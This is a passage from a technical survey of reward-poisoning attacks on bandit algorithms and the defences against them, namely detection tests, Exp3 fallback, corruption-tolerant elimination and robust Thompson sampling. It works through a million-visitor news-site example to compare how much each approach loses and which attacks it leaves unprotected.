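Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, carry the switching design over to learners that see only comparisons. In each round the learner enters several arms in a contest and observes the winner. SA-MiDEX, their algorithm for finding the arm with the best average record against all others, first compares every pair often enough to estimate a baseline winning rate. After n further comparisons of a pair, it raises an alarm if the number of wins, suitably rescaled, differs from n times the baseline by more than

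τ(√n + 1), where τ = √(8 log(N²T²/δ)).

By one lemma, the algorithm raises no alarm in a stochastic environment with probability at least 1 − δ/2. By another, it detects a total shift of at least 3τ(√n + 1) with high probability. After an alarm, the algorithm switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

The proof of the first lemma has a gap. An error in the baseline adds an amount proportional to n, but the threshold grows only like √n. If the learner compares two equally good arms throughout a million rounds, with δ = 1/T² as in the algorithm, each baseline uses about 230 comparisons. By direct calculation, more than a third of such runs end in a false alarm. The homogeneity test avoids this error because its threshold accounts for the uncertainty in both the earlier and later averages.

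Attacks can also go undetected once a single arm remains, because new comparisons of different arms then come only from random monitoring. With ten arms, monitoring produces about 455 comparisons, spread over all pairs, between the end of the baseline phase and round one million. An alarm requires at least 522 comparisons of one pair, even if every outcome contradicts the baseline.

### The fallback can be attacked too

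Switching to Exp3 protects the learner against rewards that an adversary chooses, but Exp3's regret bound applies to the rewards the learner sees, which an attacker may have changed. Ma and Zhou (2023) exploit this in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* with an attack that sets every non-target reward to the lowest valid value and leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. The target then looks like the best arm, as in the oracle attack, so a good learner settles on it.

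If the learner's regret is at most of order T^α and the target's reward always stays a fixed distance above the minimum, the attack needs to change the rewards by a total of order T^α to make the learner pull the target in all but order T^α rounds. For Exp3, α = 1/2. If the target's reward can equal the minimum, the attacker must sometimes raise it, and the bound on the total change becomes T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. The attacker needs to know α but not the algorithm. Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order T^α must change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α on some problem.

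The same argument holds on average for clicks. Suppose the attacker of the news site erases every click on the nine other articles. A standard form of Exp3 has expected regret of at most √(2TN log N), or about 6,800 clicks for a million visitors. Each display of another article now appears to lose 0.05 clicks compared with the target, so Exp3 displays the other articles at most about 136,000 times on average. The target therefore gets at least 86 percent of the displays, and the attacker erases at most about 20,400 clicks. The site loses at least 86,000 real clicks, even though Exp3's regret bound still holds for the recorded clicks.

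In an experiment with two arms over a million rounds, the attacker made Exp3 choose the worse arm 98.5 percent of the time with a total change of 14,500. Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 built to tolerate a stated amount of corruption. With an allowance of T^0.5, it chose the target in 98.3 percent of rounds. With an allowance of T^0.9, the share fell to 63.2 percent and the total change rose to 368,000. Attacking the robust version requires a larger total change, but Ma and Zhou leave open how to stop an attacker who wants to promote one arm.

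A permanent switch to Exp3 also gives an attacker a reason to provoke an alarm. For a million visitors the switch does little harm, since Exp3's regret bound is below UCB1's bound of 11,200 clicks. For a hundred million, Exp3's bound is about 68,000 clicks and UCB1's is about 15,000.

### Restarting and discarding data

Bandit algorithms designed for rewards that change over time restart after an alarm, which makes sense when the change is genuine. After an attack, restarting helps only if the operator has first removed the attacker. Otherwise, the restart deletes the clean records that made detection possible, and the attacker can shift every arm's rewards undetectably from the first pull after the restart.

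To discard only the false rewards, the learner must know which they are, and the alarm does not identify them. The learner adopts the false mean if it keeps the recent rewards during a continuing attack, or if it keeps the early rewards when the attack came first. Where the site can audit its records, checking a few dozen from each period would usually show which period contains the false rewards, for a click attack as heavy as the one in the earlier example.

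A learner can also commit to the arm that led before the contradiction and ignore later rewards. Further changes to the rewards then cannot affect its choices, but the learner can no longer correct a wrong choice of arm. Committing is reasonable only if the learner has a long record from before the attack.

### Tolerating a known amount of corruption

If the learner knows a limit C on the total change, it can do without an alarm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues analyse an algorithm called SE-WR, which pulls all remaining arms equally often and drops an arm when its average is more than two radii below the highest. The radius after n pulls is

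√(log(2NT/δ)/n) + C/n.

With high probability, the learner never drops the best arm while the attacker stays within the limit. An arm with gap Δ_i remains until n is of order log T/Δ_i² + C/Δ_i. Each pull loses Δ_i, so the arm adds log T/Δ_i + C to the regret, up to constants, and the total is of order

Σ_i log T/Δ_i + NC.

The earlier analysis by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme had C/Δ_i in place of C for each arm.

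No algorithm can avoid the NC term. In the proof, rewards have no noise, and one of N arms gives a small reward ε while the others give zero. The attacker changes every positive reward to zero, which hides the best arm for its first C/ε pulls. After about NC/(2ε) rounds, at least half the arms have each been pulled at most C/ε times, and any of them may be the best arm. By then the learner has lost up to about NC/2 in reward.

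If the adversary must act before the learner draws an arm, the same budget lasts only C/ε rounds instead of C/ε pulls, and the extra regret is of order C instead of NC.

### When the amount is unknown

Lykouris and colleagues handled unknown corruption by running several elimination procedures, or layers, in parallel. In each round, the learner picks a layer at random, with lower probability for slower layers. An adversary who acts before the draw cannot target a slow layer, so a layer used once in a thousand rounds receives only about a thousandth of the corruption. When a slow layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. Wang, Zuo and colleagues quote the regret as of order CN² log T/Δ, so the corruption C multiplies the usual regret.

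BARBAR, by Gupta, Koren and Talwar, makes the corruption an added term instead:

N (log T)²/Δ + NC.

The algorithm never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs, samples arms that looked poor less often, and bases each new estimate on the latest epoch alone. Corrupted rewards therefore stop directly affecting its estimates once the next epoch is over, even without an alarm.

Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, uses one randomised rule throughout, without layers or a switch. Akash and colleagues report that its regret is of order √(NT) against an adversary and Σ_i log T/Δ_i on a stochastic problem.

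All three designs rely on randomness that the adversary cannot see in time, but a reward attacker acts after the draw. In the layered scheme, for example, once the fast layers have dropped the best article, any display of it must come from a slower layer, so the attacker knows when to erase a click. Wang, Zuo and colleagues conclude that these defences do not carry over to such attacks.

For any learner with regret R without an attack, some attack with a total change of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. A learner with logarithmic regret on clean rewards therefore cannot withstand every attack with a total change much larger than log T. To withstand attacks with a larger total change C, its regret without an attack must be at least about order C.

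Wang, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm PE-WR makes this trade. Its phases double in length, while the amount of corruption it allows for stays constant at first and then halves with each phase. Later phases may drop the best arm by mistake, but arms with nearly the same mean remain. The regret is of order √(NT) + NC², up to logarithmic factors. With N = 10 articles and T = 1 million visitors, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is no better than T once C exceeds about 316. A second method runs copies of the algorithm with different corruption allowances and learns which to use. Its regret is of order √(NC)·T^(2/3) or NC√T, depending on how it chooses among the copies.

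A simpler option adapts Thompson sampling. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* raises the mean of each arm's probability distribution by C̄/(n + 1), where C̄ is the corruption that the learner allows for and n the arm's number of pulls. An attacker within the limit cannot make an arm look worse than it is, apart from noise. If a poor arm looks too good, the learner pulls it, and both its bonus and the attacker's influence shrink. The expected regret is of order

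√(NT log N) + N·C̄ + N.

When C is unknown, the suggested allowance is √(T log N/N), which makes the first two terms equal. For ten articles and a million visitors, the allowance is about 480. If the total change exceeds it, the theorem no longer guarantees any protection.

### Detection and tolerance on one news site

The example has a million visitors and ten articles, one with a click rate of 0.15 and nine with 0.05. The figures for SE-WR assume neutral noise and δ = N/T.

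| Approach | What it assumes | Clicks lost without an attack | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 with the homogeneity test | Fixed click rates and many genuine displays before the attack | At most about 11,200, with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm | Attacks that start with the first display, and the choice after an alarm |
| Exp3 throughout | Rewards between 0 and 1 | At most about 6,800 on average | An attacker who erases clicks on all rivals |
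| SE-WR with C = 1,000 | A total change of at most 1,000 | About 37,600 | Larger attacks |
| Robust Thompson sampling with C̄ = 480 | A total change of at most 480 | About 4,300 from the bonus, plus ordinary exploration | Larger attacks |

SE-WR would lose about 10,200 genuine clicks with C = 0. Allowing for 1,000 false clicks adds more than 27,000 to that loss, even if no attack comes. Once C exceeds about 3,300, SE-WR cannot drop any article within a million visitors and loses 90,000 clicks. The site can therefore protect itself only against fairly small attacks.

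Neither method protects the site from the attack that erases nine in ten of the best article's clicks from the start. The homogeneity test cannot detect it. SE-WR with C = 1,000 keeps the best article, but it also keeps the other nine, because no apparent gap is large enough to eliminate any of them. The attacker fails to promote the target, which gets only a tenth of the displays, but the site still loses about 90,000 clicks.

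Running the homogeneity test alongside SE-WR can detect some larger attacks. To remove the best article with the fewest changes, an attacker erases all of that article's clicks and records a click for every display of the target. With C = 1,000, this takes about 2,800 changes and removes the best article after about 2,500 displays of each article. If the attacker then stops, the target's recorded rate falls so fast that the test raises an alarm within about 400 more displays. The site would then have to restore the articles it dropped.

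A patient attacker can avoid that alarm. If the attacker erases all the best article's clicks over 50,000 displays and adds only about 1,900 clicks to the target, SE-WR drops the best article halfway through the million visitors. The target's recorded click rate is then only 0.04 too high, and it falls too slowly afterwards to trigger the test. This attack takes about 9,400 changes, more than three times as many as the conspicuous one.
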